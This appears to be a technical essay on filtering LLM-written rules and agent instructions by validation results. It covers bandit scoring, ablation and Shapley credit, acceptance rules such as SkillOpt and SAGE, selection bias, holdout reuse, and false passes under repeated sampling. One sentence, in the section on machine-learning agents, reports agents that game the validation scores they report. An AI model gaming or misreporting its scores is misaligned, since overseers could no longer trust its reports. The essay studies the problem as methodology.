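If a later step can correct a false statement, success is much weaker evidence that the statement was true. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that first describes a list transformation in words and then writes programs based on the description. If a program fails on the examples, the model is shown the error and revises the program. Another model judged whether the descriptions were correct. When none of them was,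 the system still produced a program that solved the test example in 37% of trials, compared with 95.9% when a correct description reached the programming step. A filter based on success would therefore have credited many false descriptions. The search also used up to 257 model calls per task.

Lessons for agents are probably more like these descriptions than like sums in base 16. An agent can ignore a false lesson, or notice that it failed and try something else.

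### Trying one statement at a time

HypoGeniC tests each hypothesis separately, which avoids the problem of bad rules passing because they were tested together with good ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* to write hypotheses about what makes a hotel review fake or a tweet popular. The model first writes some hypotheses from a few examples. For each further training example, it makes a separate prediction with each of the k hypotheses with the highest current reward. If too many of these predictions are wrong, the example goes into a pool. Once the pool is full, the model uses it to write new hypotheses.

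The reward comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown odds. It combines a hypothesis's record so far with a bonus for having had few tests:

reward = share of correct predictions + α √(log t / n)

n is the number of examples on which the hypothesis has been tried, t is the number of training examples so far, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose t is 100 and α is 0.5. A hypothesis with 40 correct predictions out of 50 has a reward of 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95. One with 7 out of 10 has a lower accuracy but a higher reward, 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04, so it has priority for the next test. This reduces the number of calls, because a hypothesis that keeps failing soon drops out of the top k. With the 200 training examples used in the experiments and a k of 10, scoring takes about 2,000 calls.

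In one test, customers in an invented shop always bought shoes that matched their shirts. HypoGeniC found this rule, and predictions reached 100% accuracy. Reviews and tweets had no known true rule to check against. A hypothesis such as "tweets with more detail get more retweets" describes a tendency, and its reward measures how well a model predicts when using it. The rewards also come from training examples, though the researchers measured final accuracy on held-out ones. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) points out that both HypoGeniC and Hypotheses-to-Theories need questions with known answers.

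More recent work tries to learn about several hypotheses from one test. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions* (2026) represents hypotheses as points in a space, so that a result for one also changes the estimates for its neighbours. It also uses easily obtained predictions from a model and corrects their bias with real measurements. One of its datasets has 54 hypotheses about how different messages affect people's visits, all measured in the field.

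Besides requiring more calls, testing statements separately can reject rules that are useful only together. For example, a rule for when to check an order's date and a rule for where to find that date might each fail if tested alone.

### Removing, masking and swapping statements

A developer can measure what a statement adds to the others by removing it and running the tasks again. *Beyond Gain* (2026) scores a skill (a set of instructions for one kind of job) as the agent's success rate with the skill minus its rate without it, using three runs for each. Each task has only one skill, so no other skill can interfere. With ten statements and 100 validation tasks, running every task once with the full set and once without each statement takes 1,100 runs.

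Removal gives misleading results when statements overlap. The List Functions library contained both "return the third element" and "select the third element". Removing either one would probably change nothing, so each would appear useless, even though removing both could hurt performance.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, deal with this by averaging a statement's contribution over all possible combinations of the others. Ten statements have 1,024 combinations, so testing them all on 100 tasks takes 102,400 runs. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies the idea to the steps of a single skill and reduces the computation with an approximation that reuses stored results. Removing the steps with the highest values clearly lowered performance, so the values reflect what the agent uses.

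Testing a random sample of combinations takes even less compute. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes ASSAY, which includes each rule in a trial with a probability of 40%. For each rule and task, it subtracts the success rate in trials without the rule from the rate in trials with it. Testing 12 random selections of rules on 15 development tasks takes 180 agent runs, regardless of the number of rules. For a new task, ASSAY then leaves out rules that seemed to reduce success on similar tasks. On the regular test tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated consumer apps, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 82.1% without any rules to 88.7%. Part of this gain may come from five handwritten templates that the researchers added to the learned rules.

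The harmful rules that ASSAY found were not necessarily false. One told the agent to verify playback on Spotify, which may be good advice for Spotify. But when the agent was buying a coffee grinder on Amazon, the rule distracted it from the size limit. The rule's average effect was a loss of 6.7 percentage points. Other rules helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so their average effect was near zero, and a single overall score would have missed both the benefit and the harm.

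Removing a rule also shortens the prompt, which can change the result. *CausalEvo* (Zhang, 2026) therefore swaps one rule for another, keeping the number of rules constant. At each step, it chooses four of six candidate rules for medical calculations. It makes six swaps, runs each pair of rule sets on the same case, and estimates the rules' relative values from the differences in score. This takes 12 calls per step, or 288 over the full 24-step run.

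| Method | What it runs | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses-to-Theories | Each training question once, counting all the rules used | 2,000 calls |
| HypoGeniC | The k best hypotheses, separately, on 200 examples | 200 × k calls |
| Removal, one at a time | The full set, and the set without each statement | 1,100 runs for 10 statements and 100 tasks |
| Exact Shapley values | Every combination of statements | 102,400 runs for 10 statements and 100 tasks |
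| ASSAY | 12 random selections on 15 tasks | 180 agent runs, each of up to 40 steps |
| CausalEvo | Pairs of rule sets that differ by one rule | 288 calls |

These figures leave out the calls that write the statements, except in Hypotheses-to-Theories, where the model writes and tests them in the same call. They also leave out the calls used to choose thresholds. Trying all 15 pairs of thresholds on CLUTRR's 200 validation questions could take up to 3,000 calls, more than the scoring itself.

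The estimates that take the least computation are very noisy. In ASSAY, a rule is present in only about five of the twelve selections, so the standard deviation of its measured effect on one task can be as high as 0.29, on a scale where 1 is the difference between certain failure and certain success. A rule with no effect would often seem to help on some tasks and hurt on others. ASSAY reduces the noise to about 0.10 by averaging over the eight most similar tasks, and its better results on new tasks suggest that the estimates contain real information.

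The evidence for CausalEvo is weaker. It answered 72 of 120 held-out cases correctly, against 62 without any rules, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. To test whether the credit assignment mattered, Zhang shuffled the estimated values among the rules before each selection. On a separate set of 24 cases, the system solved 17 with the original values, 15 with the shuffled values, and 15 with no rules.

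## Decide whether a measured gain is real

CausalEvo's lead of ten cases out of 120 could have been luck, and the same is true whenever a candidate scores higher than the text it would replace. An agent may fail a task it passed before, and a validation set contains only a few of the tasks that matter. A filter's simplest acceptance rule makes no allowance for chance and keeps any candidate with a strictly higher validation score.

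### SkillOpt keeps any improvement

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) uses this rule to edit an agent's written instructions. In each step, the agent attempts about 40 training tasks with the current instructions. A second model, the optimizer, reads the records in groups of eight, looks for recurring patterns, and proposes passages to add, delete or replace. It ranks these edits and applies at most four, a limit that falls to two later in the run. The agent then solves the validation tasks with the edited instructions, which replace the current version only if they score strictly higher. Unlike MLCopilot, SkillOpt also scores the original instructions before the first edit, so the first candidate has a score to beat.

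SkillOpt also records rejected edits and the drop in score that followed each one. The optimizer reads this record before proposing more edits in the same pass through the training data, to avoid repeating failed ideas. Without the record, GPT-5.5's test scores were 1.6, 4.6 and 2.4 points lower on three benchmarks. The last difference is weak evidence that the record helps, because two runs with apparently identical settings scored 61.3 and 56.5 on that benchmark, LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about mathematical theorems.

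Yang and colleagues tried 52 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software, and in each one SkillOpt did at least as well as every alternative, including instructions written by human experts. Over six benchmarks, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.8% on the test data without instructions and 82.3% with the ones from SkillOpt. On spreadsheet tasks, its score rose from 41.8% to 80.7%. The final instructions for each benchmark came from only one to four accepted edits.

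The exact size of these gains is less certain. The researchers tested different SkillOpt settings on three benchmarks. GPT-5.5's headline scores on these benchmarks (87.3, 80.7 and 66.9) match the best results from those tests, excluding one that divided the data differently, while the default settings gave 87.1, 77.5 and 61.3. The researchers don't explain how they chose the settings for the headline results. If they chose them by test score, the headline figures are somewhat too high. Even so, the default settings gave large improvements. On LiveMath, for example, GPT-5.5 scored only 37.6 without instructions.

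Yang and colleagues argue that the gate, the step that accepts or rejects an edit, stops harmful edits from accumulating, but they don't report a run without it. The closest thing to one is a pilot study in *SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026), in which a coding assistant revised the instructions for GPT-5.4-nano once, from a single batch of runs and with no validation. The revised instructions did worse than the originals on spreadsheets, but better than SkillOpt's on LiveMath and on questions about images of documents. A gate would probably have caught the failure on spreadsheets. The two successes aren't strong evidence against gates, because the assistant also worked quite differently from SkillOpt's optimizer.

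### How far luck can raise a score

Suppose an agent can solve 60% of all tasks of some kind, and a developer tests it on 50 of them. The standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or about 7 points, so it could easily score 53% or 67% by chance.

Suppose a model writes 20 sets of instructions that are all equally good, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will seem to solve about 73% of tasks, 13 points more than it really does. This is called selection bias, or the optimizer's curse. Each score is unbiased before the choice, but choosing the highest favours candidates whose errors happened to be positive.

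The table shows how many points above 60% the winner would score, on average, if every candidate's true success rate were 60%.

| Validation tasks | Standard error | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

These figures are calculated as if the candidates' errors were independent. But all the candidates face the same tasks, and similar candidates mostly solve the same ones, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Luck therefore differs less between candidates, and selecting the best one introduces less bias.

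Requiring each gain to pass a statistical test can still let through gains that were luck if there are many candidates. At the usual 5% level, a worthless candidate passes at most one time in twenty. With 20 worthless candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent and each has the full 5% error rate. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 candidates would have to pass at the 0.25% level.

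Many validation sets have fewer than 50 items. Shen and colleagues note that SkillOpt's original data split left only 10 to 20 validation items each for LiveMath and OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about office documents. At that size, a single item changes the score by 5 to 10 points. SkillOpt also stores the winning candidate's score and doesn't measure it again, so a lucky score can block later candidates that are actually better.

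Zhou and colleagues found that three programs of this kind produced almost no improvement on new tasks. They also calculated how much of the reported gains luck could explain. For each validation task, they estimated how likely the agent was to solve it with the original instructions. They then simulated the selection process with candidates identical to the original, so any gain was luck. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SkillOpt and a similar program called GEPA had shown gains of 3 to 17 points on up to 30 validation tasks. Depending on the run, the simulation matched or exceeded the reported gain 56% to 94% of the time.

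Part of this was due to unlucky starting scores. In each of these runs, the starting score for the original instructions was the lowest of the two or three recorded, one to five tasks below the others. When the researchers drew the starting score at random instead, luck produced an average gain of only 0.6 to 2.3 tasks. On the customer-service benchmark, the chance of matching the reported gains by luck fell to between 2% and 17%. Developers can avoid this problem by scoring the original instructions several times and using the average.

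### The gap in machine-learning agents

An agent that builds machine-learning models writes many programs, scores them on validation data and submits the one with the best score. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Toledo and colleagues on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from data-science competitions. Choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score increased the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found a similar gap on a percentile scale. When the agent made several independent attempts, the one it chose by validation score averaged 64.2, while the best one by test score averaged 71.0.

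Both gaps somewhat exaggerate what a better acceptance rule could achieve, because choosing by test score also favours programs that scored well on the test data by chance. But validation scores are still an imperfect guide. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found them only 72.2% accurate as a proxy for test performance.

Luck is not the only cause of false gains. *AIRA_2* also blames bugs that inflate validation scores and agents that game the scores they report, and no statistical test can detect either problem. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* tried giving agents strict instructions on how to validate. The agents chose slightly better programs, but the best program they had to choose from was worse. The paper also describes a stronger safeguard, which is to never give the agent access to the validation answers.

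Test scores can fall below validation scores because of overfitting or for other reasons, such as harder test cases. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, therefore compares the agents' gap with that of a fixed design on the same data. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the best-known designs also had a gap, but the agents' gap was larger by 0.107 points of reward (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden test cases, leaving roughly 0.05 that overfitting might explain.

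### Why reusing the validation set makes it worse

In a loop, each result can influence what the model writes next, so information about the validation set gradually gets into the candidates. This can happen even if the loop reveals only scores and never the correct answers. Suppose we have 21 sets of random answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. Some sets will score below 50%, and if we reverse every answer in those, the 21 sets average about 56%. The best of the original sets would score about 63%, but a majority vote over all 21 adjusted sets would score about 70%. On new questions, the vote would still be right only half the time, because we have only fitted the answers to the validation set.

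Two well-known remedies from 2015 limit how much each reply reveals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced one of them, the reusable holdout. A program compares each candidate's score on the training set with its score on the validation set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the validation set. If they differ by more than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the validation score, also with noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the developer needs new validation data.

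Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score, rounded, only if that score beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the best score so far is 70. A candidate that scores 73 is reported as 70, and one that scores 76 is reported as 75. This keeps small differences, which are mostly noise, from guiding the search.

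Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a simpler version that replies only whether a candidate improved on the best so far. With few possible sequences of replies, there are also few candidates that the search could end with, so we can put a limit on the error of all of them at once. If N is the number of possible sequences, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the acceptable risk of error, the measured accuracy is within

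√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

of the true accuracy. The researchers allow 50 candidates and at most seven improvements, with a total risk of 5%. For the first improvement there is only one possible sequence, and for the seventh there are about 14 million. With 5,000 validation examples, the limits are 2.4 points and 4.7 points. With 50 examples, the same formula gives 24 and 47 points, which is too wide to be useful. The Ladder can limit the damage from reuse, but it can't make a small validation set precise.

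Claude Opus agents working on eight machine-learning datasets produced models at least as good with yes-or-no replies as with full scores. Bertran and colleagues also note that researchers have reused some benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting, which they explain by saying that successful strategies are usually simple. A description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) was enough for another agent to largely reproduce the results without seeing the validation set. This is reassuring for large datasets like theirs, which had at least 5,000 validation examples, but a filter for agent instructions may have only 30.

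SkillOpt's record of rejected edits reveals more than the Ladder does, because it includes the size of each drop in score. Developers could leave these numbers out of the record. I expect most of the record's benefit comes from the descriptions of what failed, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

### SAGE compares results item by item

An overall score doesn't show which items an edit fixed and which it broke. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps SkillOpt's optimizer but replaces its acceptance rule with one that uses this item-level information. This SAGE is unrelated to the fine-tuning system of the same name.

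1. Run the current instructions and the edited ones on the same validation items.
2. Count the wins, w, which are items that only the edited version solves, and the regressions, ℓ, which are items that only the current version solves. Ignore the rest.
3. Calculate the weighted gain, w − λℓ, where λ is at least 1. If λ is 2, each regression cancels two wins. The gain must be positive.
4. Calculate how likely luck would be to produce at least this many wins. The probability must be below a chosen level, α.
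5. Divide the regressions by the number of items that the current version solves. The result must not exceed a cap, τ.

SAGE accepts an edit only if it meets all three conditions. Comparing both versions on the same items removes much of the noise, because a hard item is hard for both.

Step 4 is an exact binomial test. If λ is 1, it treats each item that changed as the toss of a fair coin, because an edit with no real effect should produce wins and regressions equally often. With 8 wins and no regressions, the probability is (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or 0.4%. With 5 wins and 3 regressions, it is the sum of the probabilities of 5, 6, 7 and 8 wins in eight tosses: (56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 93/256, or 36%. The sum must include the observed number of wins, because otherwise the probability for 8 wins and no regressions would be zero.

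For larger values of λ, the coin is biased towards wins and lands on a win with probability λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 2, an edit has to produce significantly more than two wins per regression.

| Wins | Regressions | Probability if λ = 1 | Probability if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 3.1% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 36.3% | 74.1% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1% | 10.4% |

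SkillOpt would accept the edit in every row. At the 5% level, SAGE's test would reject two of the edits if λ is 1 and all but one if λ is 2. The edits in the last two rows both have a net gain of eight items, but if λ is 2, the test would reject the one with a single regression and accept the other.

Another common way to correct for selection bias is to move every score towards the average. Wang and colleagues argue that this works poorly here because candidates that share a validation set have correlated errors and because more accurate scores don't necessarily give a more accurate ranking.

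### Fewer regressions and higher scores

The researchers compared the two acceptance rules on five benchmarks with four models, using the same number of proposed edits. The regression rate is the share of already solved items that an accepted edit breaks. The table gives the range of regression rates over the four models, along with their average final scores. One version of SAGE used the paired comparison without the significance test.

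| Benchmark | Regression rate, SkillOpt | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, SkillOpt | Final score, SAGE without the test | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 27.5–39.4% | 0% | 36.9 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 13.5–20.2% | 0% | 51.7 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| SearchQA | 2.4–5.9% | 1.3–3.7% | 77.2 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| OfficeQA | 38.7–45.6% | 0% | 39.4 | 48.3 | 52.2 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5–9.6% | 0–5.1% | 67.7 | 72.1 | 74.5 |

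SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 settings and the same rate in the other. It had the highest final score in all 20, on average 8.7 points above SkillOpt's. Without the test, SAGE still scored 6.2 points above SkillOpt, so the test added the other 2.5. Paired counts alone can't explain this benefit, because when λ is 1, requiring more wins than regressions is the same as requiring a higher score. The benefit presumably came from giving regressions extra weight or capping them.

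Wang and colleagues conclude that SAGE helps most where SkillOpt's rule causes the most regressions. This fits the results on LiveMath and OfficeQA, but not on the other benchmarks. SkillOpt's regression rate was several times higher on SpreadsheetBench than on SearchQA, yet SAGE improved the final score by 2.6 points on SpreadsheetBench and 6.0 on SearchQA.

A regression rate of zero is also hard to interpret, because a filter that rejects every edit would have one too. The researchers don't report how many edits SAGE accepted, how well the original instructions did, or which values of λ, α and τ they used, so it is unclear how much SAGE improved the instructions rather than just avoided making them worse. Some of the regressions may also be unrelated to the edits. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same instructions twice, typically between 1.9% and 7.8% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark,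 succeeded in the first run but failed in the second.

The test controls the risk of a false acceptance in each comparison but not over the whole run, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The 64% figure for 20 worthless candidates shows why this matters. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates, 8 wins to 0 would not be enough to accept an edit. It would need 9 wins to 0, which has a 0.2% probability of happening by chance.

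### Do validation gains carry over to the test set?

Yang and colleagues found that SkillOpt's validation and test scores moved together during a run, which suggests that its simple rule selects real improvements. They show this in graphs for three benchmarks but don't give the numbers.

Chen, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *TeleTune* for an agent that uses business software. Their filter keeps an edit to the instructions if it helps a model predict the recorded actions of people using the software. They tested four successive versions of the instructions on live tasks. The success rate rose from 74.1% with the first version to 92.3% with the last, and versions with higher validation scores also had higher success rates. This was a single run, but the gains were large and the validation measure was quite different from the live test.

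Zhou and colleagues, however, found larger gains on validation tasks than on test tasks. On the customer-service benchmark, validation scores rose by another 6.7 points after the first accepted edit, while the improvement on the test set changed by no more than 2.7 points. Across ten sets of instructions from SkillOpt and GEPA, the final version newly solved 12.5% of the validation tasks and newly failed 2.7%, compared with 8.9% and 6.9% of the test tasks.

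I think this disagreement comes mainly from the quality of the original instructions. When these are poor, a good edit can produce a gain much larger than the noise, and both scores rise. In SkillOpt's spreadsheet result, for example, GPT-5.5 started at only 41.8%. Zhou and colleagues started from a carefully written procedure, which left less room for improvement.

When optimization started from just three words, "Solve the task," GPT-6-Luna's test score on a benchmark of business workflows rose from 25.0% to 43.3% with SkillOpt and 44.4% with GEPA, about as high as from the better starting point. On the customer-service benchmark, the three-word version already did nearly as well as the careful procedure, and optimization raised validation scores by 7 to 10 points without improving test scores. Requiring a strictly higher score is a reasonable rule while edits still make a large difference,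 but it becomes unreliable once the remaining improvements are small.

### The price of a stricter rule

Stricter rules also reject real improvements. Zhou and colleagues simulated this with candidates identical to the current instructions and candidates that truly solve two more validation tasks. They used three benchmarks, one with 9 validation tasks and two with 30 each.

| Acceptance rule | Identical candidates accepted | Better candidates accepted |
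|---|---|---|
| Higher score in one run | 24–41% | Not reported |
| Lead of 2, 4 or 5 tasks, depending on the benchmark | 2.7–3.2% | 14–21% on the two larger sets |
| Higher score in each of two runs | 6–17% | 55–94% |
| Higher total over three runs | 34–45% | Not reported |

The required lead rejects nearly all the identical candidates, but on the larger sets it also rejects about four in five of the better ones. It would have rejected 29 of the 30 edits that the optimizers kept with DeepSeek. Requiring the candidate to win twice is a much better compromise. Adding up three runs accepts more identical candidates than a single run, because ties become rarer and any lead is enough for acceptance.

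SAGE's test is similarly demanding on small validation sets. Even if λ is 1, an edit needs at least five wins and no regressions to pass at the 5% level. That is a gain of 10 percentage points on a set of 50 tasks, 25 points on 20 tasks and 50 points on 10 tasks. In a more typical case, an edit might fix 10% of all tasks and break 5%, a real gain of five points. A developer would need nearly 400 validation tasks to have an 80% chance of accepting that edit.

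*SkillSpec* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to decide whether to accept new instructions. It compares several candidates with the current instructions and reruns only the best two, to save computation. In most of the experiments, each finalist went through the whole validation set three times. To be accepted, it had to gain at least three tasks in total, with no net loss in any run. SkillSpec's average test score over four models was 3.4 points higher than SkillOpt's. Its optimizer also wrote candidates differently, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the acceptance rule.

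A later stage of SkillSpec goes back to accepting any higher score from a single run. In one case, the changes from this stage fixed 58 answers and broke 52 on a test set of 1,400 questions. By the exact test with λ set to 1, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 32% of the time. In another case, the changes fixed 14 answers and broke 13, and the same probability is exactly 50%. The test score rose in both cases, but neither gain is good evidence of a real improvement.

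Repeated runs reduce the noise from an agent that solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. They don't help if the validation tasks happen to be unrepresentative, because every run uses the same tasks. To reduce that error, a developer needs more tasks.

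## Decide when to stop generating candidates

A developer also has to decide how many candidates to compare. Stopping early saves computation and gives false or worthless statements fewer chances to pass the filter.

Diminishing returns are a reason to stop early and save computation. If the candidates' true quality is normally distributed and the scores are exact, going from 20 to 40 candidates doubles the computation but raises the expected quality of the best one by only 0.29 standard deviations. False acceptances, however, increase in proportion to the number of false candidates. If 5% of false statements pass the filter and every statement that passes is kept, 20 false candidates produce one false acceptance on average and 40 produce two.

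Zhang and colleagues call MLCopilot's stopping rule early stopping, a term from neural-network training, where it serves a different purpose. Each training step changes the same network. After enough steps, the network starts to fit accidental patterns in its training data and its error on the validation set rises, so the developer goes back to an earlier version. MLCopilot writes each candidate from scratch, so the fiftieth is no more overfitted than the first. However, choosing the candidate with the best validation score can overfit to the validation set, and the best score so far won't reveal this because it can only go up. SkillOpt falls between the two because each edit builds on the last accepted version.

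### The arithmetic of patience

With a patience of 3, MLCopilot stops at the fourth failure in a row. Such a run is weak evidence that no better candidates exist.

If all candidates are equally good and their scores never tie, the best of n + m candidates is equally likely to be at any position in the sequence. The chance that none of the next m beats the best of the first n is therefore

n / (n + m).

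With m = 4, this probability is 20% after one candidate, 50% after four and 80% after sixteen. The loop becomes more likely to stop simply because it has run longer, whether the candidates are all excellent or all useless. It also records improvements that aren't real. Among 20 equally good candidates, the expected number of new best scores is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. The first candidate is always one of these, and the other 2.6 are due to luck.

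Stopping after a few draws without improvement often misses better candidates when they exist. If one draw in ten is better, six draws include no better candidate 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time, even with perfectly accurate scores. It takes 29 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Six failures in a row don't rule out that better candidates are common. If 39% of draws were better, six draws would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

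A lucky early score makes this worse. Suppose the validation set has 50 tasks, and the first candidate would solve 60% of all such tasks but happens to solve 36 of these 50, or 72%. A later candidate that would solve 70% of all such tasks has only a 33% chance of scoring above 36. Its chance would have been 92% if the first candidate had scored 30, which is 60% of 50. With a patience of 3, even if every later candidate were as good as this one, the loop would stop after four of them and return the first candidate about 20% of the time.

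Stopping doesn't correct the winner's score either. In this example, the loop ends with a recorded score of 72% for a candidate whose true rate is 60%. Rerunning the current best alongside each new candidate would remove only some of the luck in that score, because the tasks would stay the same.

Patience is a reasonable way to save money but a poor way to limit false acceptances. Each success, even a lucky one, resets the count of consecutive failures, so nobody knows in advance how many candidates the loop will test. A fixed maximum directly limits the number of chances for a false acceptance, and the developer can use that maximum in a correction such as Bonferroni's.

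### Trying again until the tests pass

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied what happens when a model keeps writing programs until one passes an imperfect set of tests. The study used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, which served as the filter. Extended versions of the benchmarks add many more tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of these. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

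Some wrong programs passed the original tests because those tests left out a kind of input. One task was to find the positive numbers in a list. A model's program found them but also converted them to whole numbers, which would turn 2.5 into 2. The original tests used only whole numbers, so the program passed.

Weaker models produced more of these false passes. The share of correct programs among those that passed the original tests rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single try. This share is a ceiling on the accuracy that repeated tries can reach, because trying again doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. For several weak models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on one try, so no number of tries would have matched it. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

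Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for errors. A correct program earned 1 point, a false pass lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. For every limit up to 200 tries, they averaged the score over 1,000 random orderings of the same programs. Although the score did not count computation, the best limit was often below 10. When a false pass lost 4 points, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero tries.

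The best limit on tries varied considerably between models. False passes increased steeply with further tries for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so their limit could be much higher when errors did little harm. The researchers could not explain why the models differed.

### Why later passes are worse

Across a set of tasks, a program that passes on a late try is less likely to be correct than one that passes early. A model soon solves the easy tasks, so later passes come mostly from hard ones, where correct answers are rare. Within a single task, each try is independent of the last, so a program that passes on the fiftieth try is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first.

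Suppose a model gets easy and hard questions equally often and stops at the first answer that passes the filter. On an easy question, each try has a 50% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. On a hard question, the chances are 1% and 5%.

| Maximum tries | Correct answers accepted, per 100 questions | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
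|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 5.0 | 84% |
| 2 | 37.2 | 8.5 | 81% |
| 5 | 46.8 | 15.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 49.3 | 23.8 | 67% |
| 50 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 55% |
| No limit | 53.8 | 46.2 | 54% |

Raising the limit from five tries to ten adds 2.5 correct answers and 8.3 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is four tries. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is one, and if it does eight times as much, it's better not to answer.

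Figures fitted to real data for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval follow the same pattern. Stroebl and colleagues' simplified model treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of tries correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. With these numbers, the share of accepted programs that are correct falls from 84% after one try to 72% as the number of tries allowed grows without limit.

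*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which examines repeated sampling for training models in mathematics, gives a formula for the risk on a single kind of question. If a share α of the model's answers is correct, all correct answers pass, and a share ε of the wrong ones passes too, the probability that a passing answer is wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

Suppose a check accepts every correct candidate and 5% of wrong ones (ε = 5%). With this same check, 4.8% of accepted candidates are wrong if the model is right half the time, and 49% are wrong if it is right one time in twenty.

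The hard topics for a filter on rules and lessons are those where the data contain no real pattern, or none that the model can find. A developer who keeps asking for a rule about late deliveries until one passes will probably get one, even if the deliveries follow none. It's safer to limit the number of candidates for each topic and accept that some topics will end up without a rule. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of discovery loops, points out that if accepted statements go into the prompt that produces the next candidates, false ones influence what the model writes later, so the same error can keep coming back.

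### Do stronger models fool the tests more often?

A more recent paper, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), seems to contradict the finding that weaker models produce more false passes. It uses the same programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, but reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. On HumanEval, the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and across 17 models it followed their accuracy almost perfectly.

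The two results are compatible because they are different conditional probabilities. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. The difference is easy to miss because both papers use the term "false positive rate" and Iyengar presents his result as a replication. The table applies Iyengar's two rates to hypothetical accuracies of 10% and 90%.

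| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and pass | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong, but pass | 13.5 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 3.3% |

A wrong program from the strong model is about twenty times as likely to pass as one from the weaker model, probably because its mistakes are subtler. But the strong model makes so few mistakes that its passing programs are still more reliable. A developer deciding whether to trust an accepted statement needs the last row of the table. The row above it matters when a new model replaces the one that wrote the candidates, because an error rate measured on the old model's candidates may then be far too low. Iyengar recommends measuring it again.

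Iyengar also shows how to save calls by stopping at the first candidate that passes. If a check only accepts or rejects, later candidates can't improve on that one. In simulations on competitive-programming tasks, stopping there saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no change in the success rate. Using the saved calls on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. However, this analysis counts a wrong answer and no answer as equal failures. If wrong answers do more harm, moving calls to unsolved tasks could be a mistake, because false passes are most likely there.

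Another option is to check each candidate more times instead of generating more candidates. This helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one verdict from a language model with the majority of nine, drawing the judges at random from a pool of eight. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine verdicts raised the average ceiling on accuracy from 57% to 64%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the ceiling stayed at 72% because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra votes mostly repeated the same errors.

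### Tests that remain valid under repeated looks

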